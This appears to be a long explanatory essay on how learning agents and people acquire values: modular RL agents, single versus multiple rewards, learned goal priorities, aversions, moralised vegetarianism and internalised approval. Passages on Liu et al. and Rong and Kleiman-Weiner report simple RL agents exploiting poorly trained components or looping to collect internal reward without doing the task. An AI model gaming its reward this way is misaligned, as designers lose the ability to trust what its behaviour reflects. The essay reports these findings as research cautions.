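The agents lived in a simulated grid containing four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent could see only the squares around it and its own four internal levels, one for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and rose when the agent moved to a square that held the matching resource. An agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful met that need while its other three levels fell. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

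One type of agent had a single neural network, and its reward was the reduction in a combined measure of the agent's shortfalls in four needs. The other type had four smaller networks, with about the same number of parameters in total. Each network's reward depended on one need, and the agent took the action with the highest sum of Q-values across the four networks.

The single-network agent needed a long period of random moves at the start of its life to do well. The modular agent did as well as the best single-network agents, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one module's preferences provides exploration for the others. When the food module has the strongest preference, the agent exploits what that module has learned and goes to the food. On the way, the water module learns about places where its own preferences would not have led the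 agent.

In a second test, halfway through the agents' lives, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth internal level at 20, a value the agents had never experienced. The modular agent kept its other three needs satisfied, but the single-network agent's other levels were disrupted and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of this second result. A module's drive, the quantity it is rewarded for reducing, is the square of its level's distance from the target. The single network's drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. Suppose food is 1 unit short and everything else is on target. Both formulas give a drive of 1, so correcting the shortage earns a reward of 1. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, it is 15 away from its target, and the single network's drive is √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 225.002. Correcting the food shortage lowers that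 to 225, for a reward of only 0.002, while the food module would still get 1. By the published formulas, the change nearly wiped out the single network's reward for looking after the other three needs. Adding the four squares instead would have avoided this and made the comparison a fairer test of having separate learners.

The modules in this experiment also used Q-learning, so they lacked the guarantee that Russell and Zimdars proved for Sarsa. That probably did little harm, because in these agents a reward one step later counted for half as much. With the same discount, the modules' combined estimate for Ana's trip into town would fall from 20 to 10, below the 14 for staying at home, so she would decide correctly.

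*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, extended the comparison to a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without being made to and coped better when the environment changed. They also balanced their needs better as the number of conflicting needs grew. In further analysis, the group traced the last two advantages to the modular agents' exploration and to the efficient way separate networks represent the problem.

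The group suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as made up of several selves. The simulations show that such a design would be useful, so evolution could have favored it, but they are not evidence that it did. The selves in these agents are also simpler than the ones people describe. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, a review, describes them as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 version, that competition consists of adding four numbers. No module can negotiate with another, hide information from it or try to change its goals.

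### Is one number enough?

AI researchers disagree about whether one reward can capture several goals. Silver, Singh and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward could account for most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. A squirrel that maximises food, for instance, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. The reward in their paper is a single number, which they note can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

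Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), where "scalar" means a single number rather than a separate number for each objective. They argued that maximising a weighted sum cannot produce some compromises, that an agent trained on one fixed combination adapts slowly when priorities change, and that a powerful agent maximising a single number would be unsafe if the number left out something important.

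In Ana's example, suppose the compromise, restaurant B, gets worse and now scores 4 for taste and 4 for approval. With equal weights it totals 8, while A and C each total 10. B beats A only if w is above 1.5 and beats C only if w is below 2/3, so no weight makes it the best. Yet Ana might reasonably prefer B, because it is the only restaurant where neither the taste nor the approval would make her miserable.

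This shows that a weighted sum is not enough, but a different formula can still produce one number. If Ana's reward is the lower of the two scores, B gets 4 and the other restaurants get 0. But this formula fails if she cares about her week as a whole, because by alternating between A and C she would average 5 for taste and 5 for approval, which is better than B on both. Rewarding her for the lower of her two weekly totals requires a record of what she has already had that week. An agent can keep such a record as part of its situation, much as Dulberg's agents kept track of their internal levels. The reward can then still be one number, though no longer a fixed score for each restaurant.

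Absolute priorities are harder to represent with a single number. Someone might refuse to give up any honesty for any amount of pleasure, and consider pleasure only when two options are equally honest. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if honesty and pleasure can both vary continuously, no way of giving each option a single number can reproduce this ranking. But if the list of options is finite, a large enough weight on honesty produces the same ranking.

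Silver and colleagues are mostly right about what one number can rank at a given moment, but Vamplew and colleagues have the better case when priorities change. An agent that has stored only totals can't work out what it would want under new weights, whereas one with separate estimates can partly work it out by adding them up again. The modular agents don't settle the argument in favour of lists, because they also end up with one number for each action, added up after each module has learned. In shard theory, many small learned values compete for influence over a decision, so they too are combined only when the agent acts. Dulberg and colleagues cite doubts among neuroscientists about whether the brain uses a common currency for such trade-offs.

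### Learning which goal should come first

So far the weights have come from outside the learning process, from a designer or from the state of a body. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns them. They call the learned weights "emotional preferences" because one function of emotion is to determine which goal matters most right now, but they don't claim that the agent feels anything.

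Liu and colleagues trained an agent in two stages. They first trained an inner controller on two rewards, one for achievement and one for energy, so that it could act well under any weighting of the two. Then they froze it and trained an outer network to set the weighting based on the current situation. The outer network's only reward was 1 for every step the agent survived.

The game takes place on a grid of nine squares with one fruit tree and one battery box. Each fruit is worth 5 achievement points. A battery restores the agent's energy to 6, its maximum, and every action uses 1 unit of energy. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

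| How the agent sets its weights | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first while any battery remains, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No weights: trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The learned weights did better than any fixed weights, as one would expect if priorities should depend on the situation. They were only slightly better than the hand-written rule and partly reproduced it. In 93.3% of the situations where the outer network gave achievement nearly all the weight, no battery was left.

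The agent collected about fifteen times as much fruit as one trained only to survive, even though fruit does nothing to keep it alive and the outer network got no reward for it. Controllers that put energy first tend to ask for help once they have used up the batteries, which ends the game. Giving achievement priority at that point probably keeps the agent moving, and it picks fruit as it goes. This behaviour is left over from a reward that no longer trains anything. It isn't an acquired incentive, because the outer network isn't rewarded for fruit and would presumably drop the behaviour if something else kept the agent alive for longer.

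An agent with this structure can choose only among the behaviours that its inner controller has learned. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, which grows with the gap between the ideal behaviour and the closest one available, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The factor is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so small gaps in what the agent has learned to do can lead to large losses over a long period. The inner controller also uses a weighted sum. If B scored 4 and 4, an outer network in charge of Ana's dinners could send her to A one night and C the next, but no weights would send her to B.

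Liu and colleagues also tested a larger game with a third objective, safety, and a danger zone that could end the game. The learned weights again beat the fixed ones, with 14.81 steps against 14.24 for the best fixed weights. But the outer network sometimes prioritized energy when there were no batteries left to collect. During training with energy-heavy weights, the inner controller usually asked for help as soon as the batteries were gone, so it had little experience of running low on energy after that point. Its behavior in those unfamiliar situations happened to keep the agent alive, so the outer network learned to choose energy-heavy weights there.

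The energy setting was only a way to get useful behaviour out of a poorly trained part of the controller, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the agent wanted energy. Liu and colleagues treat this as a warning that training can exploit a system in ways its designers did not intend, and they recommend checking the learned weights instead of assuming that they reflect desirable values. They also suggest setting a minimum weight for safety, but even a high weight might not make the agent act safely in situations the controller has rarely encountered.

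## How aversions are learned, kept and turned into moral values

Pain can give a cue negative value, just as food can give it positive value. In a 1997 experiment by Killcross and colleagues, which Rigoli reviews, rats avoided pressing a lever that turned on a cue they had learned to associate with electric shock. In a gambling task that Pittig and colleagues ran in 2014, people likewise avoided options whose payouts appeared with a cue that had earlier accompanied punishment.

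Neither experiment shows that the cue had become bad in itself, because a rat that expects a shock after the cue has reason to avoid it as a warning. To rule this out, experimenters would need a counterpart to the devaluation test, in which they make the shock harmless and check whether the rat still avoids the cue. Rigoli instead cites 1972 work by Rizley and Rescorla, in which rats learned to fear a cue for shock and then a second cue that came before the first, as in the two-stage experiments with food. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but they still reacted to the second. Their fear of the second cue therefore didn't depend on their fear of the first. The doubts about the food experiments also apply here, since the rats may have linked the second cue directly to the shock, and nobody tested what they would do to avoid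 that cue.

### A sound that means safety

Animals that learn to dislike a cue for pain might also learn to like a cue for its absence. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (2014), Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues trained rats to press a lever to avoid a foot shock. Each press also produced a five-second sound, during which no shock came. A later paper, *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, explains that the rats learned to use two levers in separate sessions and were then given both at once. Both levers prevented the shock, but only one now produced the sound. The rats preferred that one, even in a test without any shocks.

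The learning rule explains how a sound that has never come with anything pleasant can gain positive value. When several cues are present, the rule compares the reward with the sum of their values. Suppose a rat expects −10 from its cage because of the shocks there, and a new sound comes on only when no shock is due. The sound starts at 0, so the total prediction is −10. No shock comes, which counts as a reward of 0, so the prediction error is +10. Shocks at other times keep the cage's value at −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sound's value rises to 5 and then climbs towards 10, as Ana's estimate of the pizza shop did.

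The rule also works in the other direction. In a 2018 study that Rigoli describes, pigeons preferred a cue that had come with food on its own to the same cue shown with a second one that had come without food. The missing food seems to have made the second cue unpleasant. Rigoli suggests that a cue's value may depend on whether it signalled something better or worse than the animal expected.

Rigoli notes that no one has shown that animals seek a safety signal for its own sake, apart from the information it gives them about shock. In Fernando's choice test, the sound didn't make the rats any safer, since both levers prevented the shock. But when the experimenters removed the sound in a second experiment, the rats made fewer avoidance presses overall and more during the period it had marked as safe. They had apparently been using the sound to tell when they could rest, so it may have been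 useful information as well as a reward.

### Why avoidance lasts

Learned aversions are unusually durable because extinction requires exposure, which successful avoidance prevents. A rat that always presses a lever in time to avoid a shock can't find out that the experimenter has switched the shocks off.

Suppose Ana tries a new noodle bar. An evening there is worth +10 to her 65% of the time and −10 the rest, so its true average is 6.5 − 3.5 = +3. She starts with an estimate of 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5. Her first evening is bad, and her estimate falls to −5. Staying at home is worth 0, so she never goes back and never learns that the average is +3. A good second evening would have raised her estimate to 2.5 and changed her mind.

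A good first evening would only have delayed the problem. At this learning rate, a bad evening moves the estimate halfway to −10, which always brings it below 0 because it starts below 10. Anyone in Ana's position therefore gives up after their first bad evening. Out of 100 such people, 35 would stop after one visit and only about 12 would return for a sixth, although the noodle bar is better than staying at home for all of them. A lower learning rate protects people who have already had several good evenings, but not those who start with a bad one. With a rate of 0.1, their estimate falls only to −1, but this is still below the value of staying at home.

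The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if Ana thought that a bad restaurant was good, she would keep going until she learned otherwise. Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Programmers reduce the problem by making learning agents occasionally try actions that seem bad. Ana might go back because her friends suggest it, or because everywhere else is closed.

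The avoidance may still be sensible. If one visit in a thousand to some place were fatal, an agent that had a frightening first visit would be right not to go back to learn more. But the persistence of an aversion is not evidence that it is correct.

### Learning to like the burn of chilli

People do go back to chilli, even though the first taste usually hurts. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli hot, activates nerve endings that detect burning heat. A child who values a mouthful at −5 and refusing it at 0 will refuse it, and so will not learn to like it. If the family's approval adds 6, the mouthful is worth 1 in total and the child keeps tasting.

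Many people who keep tasting chilli come to enjoy it. The American psychologist Paul Rozin used the term "hedonic reversal" for coming to like a sensation that people innately dislike. In 1980 he and Deborah Schiller published a study of chilli eaters in Mexico and the United States. They argued that people who like chilli still feel the burn and enjoy it, so reduced sensitivity is not the main reason for the change. Rozin's earlier attempts to produce the same change in rats had mostly failed.

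Conditioned reinforcement could explain part of why people come to like the burn of chilli, since the burn comes with food and company. Rozin also suggested that people enjoy their body's alarm when they know they are safe, as on a roller coaster, which he called benign masochism. This would fit with how hard it is to make rats like the burn, if rats can't tell a harmless burn from a harmful one. But it is hard to separate from the other explanations, because people who like chilli have usually had the food, the company and the knowledge that it is safe all at once.

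Coming to like chilli is a more drastic change than an acquired incentive, because the burn starts out as punishing rather than neutral. The person's base preference changes from negative to positive without any apparent conflict, since few people who like chilli wish they didn't.

### When eating meat becomes wrong

Rozin also studied the opposite change, in which people turn against a food they used to eat. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) defined moralisation as the process by which something morally neutral takes on moral significance. Their clearest American example was smoking, which was a matter of personal preference until people came to believe that the smoke harmed others. They predicted that moralisation would change what people enjoy as well as what they approve of, and tested this on people who avoided meat.

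The researchers collected questionnaires in 1987, mostly from people around the University of Pennsylvania, and analysed about a hundred. Of the respondents, 36 had started avoiding meat for moral or ecological reasons but not for their health, and 26 for their health but not for those other reasons. The researchers asked them whether they found meat disgusting, whether the thought of eating it made them feel sick, and how much they would like a favourite soup if it contained a drop of meat broth too small to taste. On a disgust scale combining these answers, with a maximum of about 13.5, the moral group scored 9.9 and the health group 6.9.

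The soup question is the most informative of the three. Someone who calls meat disgusting may only mean that eating it is wrong, but a drop too small to taste should bother only a person who feels the soup is contaminated. Across the whole sample, people who agreed more strongly with moral and ecological reasons liked the soup less (r = −0.55). The link with health reasons was weaker (r = −0.25).

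The prediction about enjoyment failed. Rozin and colleagues asked people to rate the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat, for a maximum total of 36. The moral group averaged 13.4 and the health group 15.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups disliked these qualities on average, so people don't seem to need a moral reason to start disliking meat. In an earlier study that Rozin and colleagues cite, 48% of vegetarians reported having craved meat, and moral and health vegetarians were equally likely to report this. People can evidently be disgusted by meat and still desire it, at least for a while.

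Some of the other findings are less secure. The moral group also gave more non-moral reasons for avoiding meat, which Rozin and colleagues took as a sign that a moral position attracts further justifications. But one of those supposedly non-moral reasons, that killing and eating animals makes people more violent, sounds moral. Rozin and colleagues also reported that the moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 against 19.9 on a scale from 9 to 27. In *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, Nuijten (2025) recommended a plan for a larger replication before any data existed. A reviewer of that plan confirmed that one of the original hypotheses, apparently the one about the range of foods rejected, loses its support when the test is recalculated.

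The standard deviation of 9.6 reported for the moral group's scores may be a misprint. With a mean of 23.8 on that scale, it can't be much above 7. Using 9.6 gives a t statistic of about 2.0, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while the published value is 4.51. If the correct standard deviation were 3.6, t would be about 4.4. The difference in disgust doesn't depend on this standard deviation.

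### Does disgust come before the moral value?

The survey shows that disgust and moral reasons go together, but not which causes the other. The respondents' memories suggest that disgust usually comes later. Of the people Rozin and colleagues surveyed, 53% agreed that they avoided meat because it was offensive, repulsive or disgusting, but only 14.4% said this had been one of their first reasons. But people may misremember why they changed their diet, especially if they now prefer a principled reason.

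*Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003) tested the idea in another way. If disgust leads people to moral objections and so to giving up meat, people who are easily disgusted should eat less of it. In a survey of 945 adults, the more easily disgusted people ate more meat. This counts against the idea that a squeamish temperament makes people vegetarian. It is weaker evidence about disgust at meat itself, since someone can be untroubled by blood or dirt and still find meat disgusting.

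Giving up meat may also increase disgust at it independently of moral beliefs. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (Becker, Kozmér and colleagues, 2022) followed 40 meat eaters who planned to give up meat for January as part of Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to try a vegan diet for the month. Only 11 avoided meat completely. Before and after the month, participants rated how disgusting they found pictures of ordinary cooked meat. The more they had cut down, the more their disgust had risen (r = −0.44 between the change in meat eaten and the change in disgust). Their initial disgust did not predict how much meat they ate during the month, after the researchers controlled for how much they usually ate.

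The study had no comparison group, and the participants had chosen to take part, so some of them may already have been turning against meat. If their disgust had grown for another reason, they would also have eaten less meat. A reaction-time test designed to detect disgust indirectly showed no link with the change in diet. Becker and colleagues propose that humans are disgusted by meat by default, which can carry infection, and that they suppress this disgust while they eat meat regularly. On this account, the disgust returns when people stop eating meat and no longer need to suppress it. Avoidance would then sustain itself in a second way. People who avoid meat already miss the good meals that might change their minds, and they would also find meat more disgusting the longer they went without it.

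Disgust does come first for some people. Becker and colleagues quote an interviewee who gagged on an undercooked bacon rind at breakfast and gave up meat on the spot, much as Ana gave up the noodle bar. They also describe an experiment in which pairing pictures of meat with disgusting images made people less willing to eat it, while the same treatment had no effect on vegetables or drinks. These cases show that disgust can make people avoid meat, but not that it produces a moral value, because a person can refuse bacon for life without thinking that anyone else should.

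Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, measured the moral value directly. They surveyed 611 students one to three times during a psychology course whose professor often discussed animal suffering. Students who felt stronger negative emotions about eating meat were more likely to see it as a moral issue at the next survey, about five weeks later, even after controlling for how much they had seen it as one before. Students moved less in that direction if they found meat tastier or made less of a connection between eating it and moral principles they already held. Rozin called this connection moral piggybacking.

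This is better evidence about which came first than a single survey can give, but it isn't specifically about disgust. The students' ratings of guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them. Guilt about eating meat already implies some moral concern, so the average may partly have measured an early form of the value it was supposed to predict. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have told the professor's colleagues what they thought the professor wanted to hear.

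In a 2017 study described by Feinberg and colleagues, Wisneski and Skitka showed people disgusting pictures. Pictures related to abortion made people treat abortion as more of a moral issue, but equally unpleasant pictures of other things did not. A 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz had suggested that even a disgusting taste makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Several laboratories repeated that experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* and found little to no support for this. People who drank something bitter judged more harshly than people given a neutral drink, but not more harshly than people given a sweet one.

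Disgust therefore seems to contribute to a moral value only when people feel it toward the thing they are judging, and even then its role is uncertain. A picture of an abortion or a film of a slaughterhouse disgusts viewers but also shows them what happens, and that information could change their minds without the disgust. The evidence that moral values produce disgust is inconclusive for a similar reason. People with moral objections to meat also stop eating it, and Becker's results suggest that stopping could be enough to cause the disgust.

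Separating the effect of a moral reason from the effect of the diet would require assigning people to both. Piazza and colleagues showed that assigning the diet is feasible in an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe. They randomly assigned some meat eaters to pledge to avoid meat for 28 days. Those people craved meat more than the comparison group did, although cravings were less likely among people who already had doubts about eating it. The study did not focus on disgust. Repeating it with a disgust measure, and giving a moral reason to half of those who pledge and a health reason to the other half, would show whether the moral value adds anything to the effect of avoiding meat.

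## Social approval and what remains when nobody is watching

Some of Feinberg's students may have objected to eating meat only to please their professor. If so, the learning rule predicts that they would lose interest once the course ended.

Suppose a child's parents praise tidying, and the praise is worth 4 and the effort −1. The child's estimate of the value of tidying rises towards 3. Years later the child lives alone, and tidying brings only the −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls from 3 to 1 after the first time, to 0 after the second and to −0.5 after the third, so the tidying should stop. Someone who tidies alone finds out every time that no praise follows, unlike a rat that avoids shocks and so never finds out whether they have stopped. Yet many people who live alone keep their homes tidy for decades. Tidiness has other benefits, such as making keys easier to find,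 but people also tip waiters in towns they will never visit again, where tipping brings them no such benefit.

Internalisation is the process by which behaviour taught by social reward continues when nobody is there to give the reward. This definition covers the behaviour but not the reason for it. Someone who tidies when alone may have come to value tidiness, may still hope for praise, or may be imagining a parent's reaction, which would also be a reward under Byrnes's concept of Approval Reward.

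### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) reproduces this puzzle in a simulation. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square, whose positions vary at random. It has 20 steps per episode, and in each it can turn on the spot without penalty or move forward with a penalty of 0.045. For the first 6,000 episodes, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and then the caregiver leaves.

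If the green square is four moves away, the trip earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there (ignoring a small discount for delay). After the caregiver leaves, the trip earns −0.18, while staying put earns 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner became good at reaching the square, then quickly stopped going once the caregiver had left. With only the penalty for moving left, staying put was the best response, so the learner had not simply forgotten what to do.

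Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave other learners a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. When the caregiver is absent, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

U is the total reward that trains the learner. Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here a penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The final move onto the green square earns −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 when the caregiver is present, and the same amount when the caregiver is absent if the prediction is accurate. After the caregiver left, learners with this network kept reaching the square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed.

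The internalised value opposes the original reward. If the learner's original preferences are Rₑ alone, it acts against them on every trip, taking a penalty of 0.18 to walk four squares for something that only its own network rewards. The penalty for moving still gives it a reason to take short routes. In this respect the learner resembles Ana on her diet, but the simulation doesn't represent any wish to be rid of the aversion to moving. One could also include the caregiver's reward in the original preferences, since Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner is socially motivated from the start. The conflict would then be milder.

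The learner could also learn new routes after the caregiver left. In another test, it trained on grids with one obstacle, then spent 6,000 episodes without the caregiver on grids with five. Learners with the internal network outperformed copies that had stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05). They did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's real rewards (p = 0.32). Predicting whether one action will earn a reward is easier than finding a whole route, so the network could still predict rewards correctly on grids where the learner hadn't yet found a route.

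This works only if the network is accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. The network's predictions were inconsistent, and the learner had found loops that collected internal reward without reaching the square. A child who had received too little feedback might similarly conclude that tidying means pushing everything under the bed.

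### Learning to help

In a further experiment, a second player was trying to reach a green square, but a boulder blocked its path. The learner could carry the boulder away, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other player reached the square. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The ordinary learner stopped helping, while the learner with the internal network continued to clear the path on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this continued helping to the "warm glow" people feel when they help others.

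A human caregiver would probably praise the learner at the moment it moved the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a simple learner would then conclude that moving boulders is the goal, and might keep moving them when nobody needed to get past. Marklund and colleagues found the same mistake in reward functions learned from human choices. To avoid it, the learner must work out why the caregiver approves.

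The internal network in the simulation learns only from the rewards that the caregiver gave while present. If it also learned from the unrewarded arrivals afterwards, its prediction would fall towards zero and the behaviour would disappear as before. The simulation therefore shows that a stored model of someone's approval is enough to keep behaviour going, provided that the learner doesn't treat that person's absence as indifference. It doesn't show how people make this distinction, though it seems a natural one, since a parent's approval doesn't change when they leave the room.

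The other limitation is that the formula omits the internal reward while a caregiver is present. If a new caregiver rewarded only reaching a red square, the learner would have no reason to go to the green one, and it would follow its old values only when alone. Someone who has internalised honesty can refuse to lie for a boss who rewards lying. To represent that, the formula would have to include Rᵢ even when a caregiver is present.

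### Wanting what other people want

People may also acquire ends by watching others. Rigoli proposes "imitative incentive learning", in which someone infers what another person is pursuing and comes to want it too. Unlike in conditioned reinforcement, the new end is not paired with food, praise or any other reward.

Many experiments on learning by observation have simpler explanations. In 1963 Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of an adult attacking a doll. Children who saw the adult rewarded were more likely to attack the doll themselves, but they may have learned only that attacking it brings rewards. In a 1961 experiment, nobody rewarded the adult, and children still copied the attacks later in a largely non-social setting. Rigoli thinks these children may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that aim.

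In a 2015 study by Garvert and colleagues, people chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. They then made the same kind of choice for someone else, who told them after each one what he or she would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's. But being told that they had chosen correctly could itself have worked as approval. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money harder, but only if they were already interested in it. The reading seems to have activated a goal they already had, and Rigoli concedes that, if anything, this result counts against his proposal.

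Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. The children did a task and got a plastic disc for each correct response, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to earn them. When they worked for discs again, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the children had come to value the discs for their own sake, since nobody had ever exchanged the discs for anything or paired them with another reward.

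This conclusion is too strong. A child who sees others being given discs may infer that discs are worth something to an adult, or may simply not want to be left out. In either case, the disc would be a means to approval or belonging, which Rigoli himself lists among innate social rewards. The experiment shows that watching others can make an object motivating when direct experience has not. To show that the disc was valued as an end in itself, the experimenters would need to test whether a child still worked for discs after learning that the other children no longer cared about them.

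### Where approval gets its force

Researchers disagree about whether the value people place on approval is innate. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments on humans and animals and report that the field has no agreed definition of a social reward. Some researchers think people are biologically predisposed to like smiles and touch, while others think social rewards acquire their value early in life by leading to food and shelter.

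*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends a version of the second view. When a caregiver is pleased, a baby tends to get food, warmth and gentle touch, and when the caregiver is upset, it may hear loud, unpleasant noise. The baby learns these correlations, and the caregiver's approval becomes valuable in itself, much as a light does after repeatedly coming before food. If so, approval is an acquired incentive, and tidiness learned through praise is two steps from food and warmth, like the tone in Rescorla's experiments.

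The paper's main claim is that approval and disapproval spread norms, which it defines as regularities in behaviour. Learning from approval is safer than learning by trial and error. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating one may die, but a scolded child is only upset. Approval is also faster. A farmer whose crop fails can't tell whether the seed, the soil or the weather was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can object to a bad technique while the farmer is using it. The teacher must have some interest in the learner's success, as parents and fellow hunters usually do, because otherwise the disapproval might be a trick.

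The paper gives inner motivation a relatively small role and argues that other people's reactions and a community's traditions keep norms going. If so, much of the behaviour that seems internalised may have been rewarded all along. This could explain why someone continues to dress modestly in a village where everyone else does. It is less able to explain why a diner tips in a town they will never visit again, unless the waiter's smile is enough of a reward. The paper also describes how norms could have spread without testing whether they did spread that way.

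### Pressure, guilt and endorsement

Two people may both keep tidying when alone, one because they would feel guilty otherwise and the other because they think a tidy home is worth having. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built this difference into self-determination theory, which they developed from the 1970s onwards. The theory describes several ways in which something that began as other people's demand can motivate a person:

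| Form of motivation | Why someone tidies |
|---|---|
| External regulation | To get praise or avoid a telling-off |
| Introjection | To avoid guilt or to feel proud |
| Identification | Because they consider a tidy home important |
| Integration | Because tidiness fits with the other things they care about |

The table lists the forms from least to most internalised, but a person need not pass through them in order. Deci and Ryan class enjoying tidying for its own sake separately, as intrinsic motivation. They hold that people move towards the more internalised forms when those around them support three basic needs: to feel competent, to feel connected to others and to feel that their actions are their own.

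Deci and colleagues tested part of this in 1994 with a deliberately dull task, in which students pressed a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a computer screen. The experimenters varied whether they gave a reason for the task, admitted that it might be boring, and spoke in terms of choice instead of obligation. They then left each student alone, free to continue or stop. Students continued for longer when the experimenters had been more supportive. In the supportive conditions, those who continued for longer also tended to report that they felt free and found the task worthwhile. Those who continued for longer in the unsupportive conditions tended to report the opposite, which Deci and colleagues interpreted as introjection.

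If that interpretation is right, we can't tell from persistence without an audience whether someone endorses a value or is responding to internal pressure. The learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid can't represent this difference, because Rᵢ is one number whether it stands for guilt or conviction. However, Deci's evidence for the difference depends on students' self-reports, and someone who has just spent ten minutes pressing a key for no reason may look for a flattering explanation.

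### Ratings that move towards the group

Psychologists who study conformity distinguish private acceptance, in which people really change their opinion, from public compliance, in which they only go along with others. One way to tell them apart is to ask people again in private. But Bond and Smith's 1996 analysis of nearly a hundred studies found that people agreed with others as much when they answered anonymously as when they answered in public. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, by contrast, reports that people moved their ratings of abstract images towards a superior's more in public than in private. When people conform equally in both conditions, it is unclear whether they changed their minds or still felt the pressure in private.

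Brain imaging provides evidence beyond self-reports. In *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, showed them ratings supposedly given by a group, and later had them rate the faces again. Disagreeing with the group produced a brain response similar to a prediction error. Activity rose in a region that responds to conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in expecting reward. The larger the response, the more people later moved towards the group's ratings. Disagreement thus seems to act like a missing reward, which is consistent with the learning rule if people expect others to share their opinion. *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* did not find the matching reward response when people agreed with others about how risky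 something was, so the result may not apply to every kind of judgment.

The change in ratings is also less certain than it seems. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, repeated the procedure with 13 students but showed them no group ratings, telling them that the ratings were on the screen but invisible. When Yu and Chen analysed the data in Klucharev's way, the students appeared to conform strongly to ratings they had never seen (p < 0.001). The cause was regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose someone who would normally give a face 5 out of 8 happens to give it 7. The computer-generated group rating is likely to be lower, because the scale leaves little room above 7. When the person returns to 5, they seem to have followed the group. Once Yu and Chen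 compared only faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared (p = 0.85). Some of the apparent conformity among Klucharev's participants was probably regression to the mean too, though this doesn't show that they ignored the group.

Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, had already matched the first ratings. They had 14 young men rate 180 women's faces from 1 to 7 and showed them invented ratings from their peers. About half an hour later, the men rated the faces again in a scanner, without seeing the peer ratings. Faces that peers had supposedly rated higher gained 0.10 points on average, and those supposedly rated lower lost 0.33. The faces with higher peer ratings also produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, another region that tracks how much something is worth to a person. Parts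 of both regions also responded when the same men won money.

Zaki and colleagues conclude that the men had privately accepted their peers' opinion, since a wish to please the experimenter has no obvious way to change activity in these regions. The result is good evidence against deliberate pretence. But the men may have remembered which faces were popular, and if agreeing with others is rewarding, the prospect of agreeing could have activated the same regions. They may also have treated the peer ratings as information about how attractive a face was, which would have given them a new belief rather than a new end. In a 2010 study that Zaki and colleagues discuss, adolescents changed their ratings of songs to match the songs' popularity without a corresponding change in activity in these regions. Instead, activity rose in regions that the researchers associated with anxiety about rejection.

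Half an hour is also a short time for a value to last. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports an effect that was still present after a day, with a control for regression to the mean. Neither study tested whether people would give anything up for their new opinion, as the learner in the grid does each time it walks to the green square.

### Why evolution might favour internalising norms

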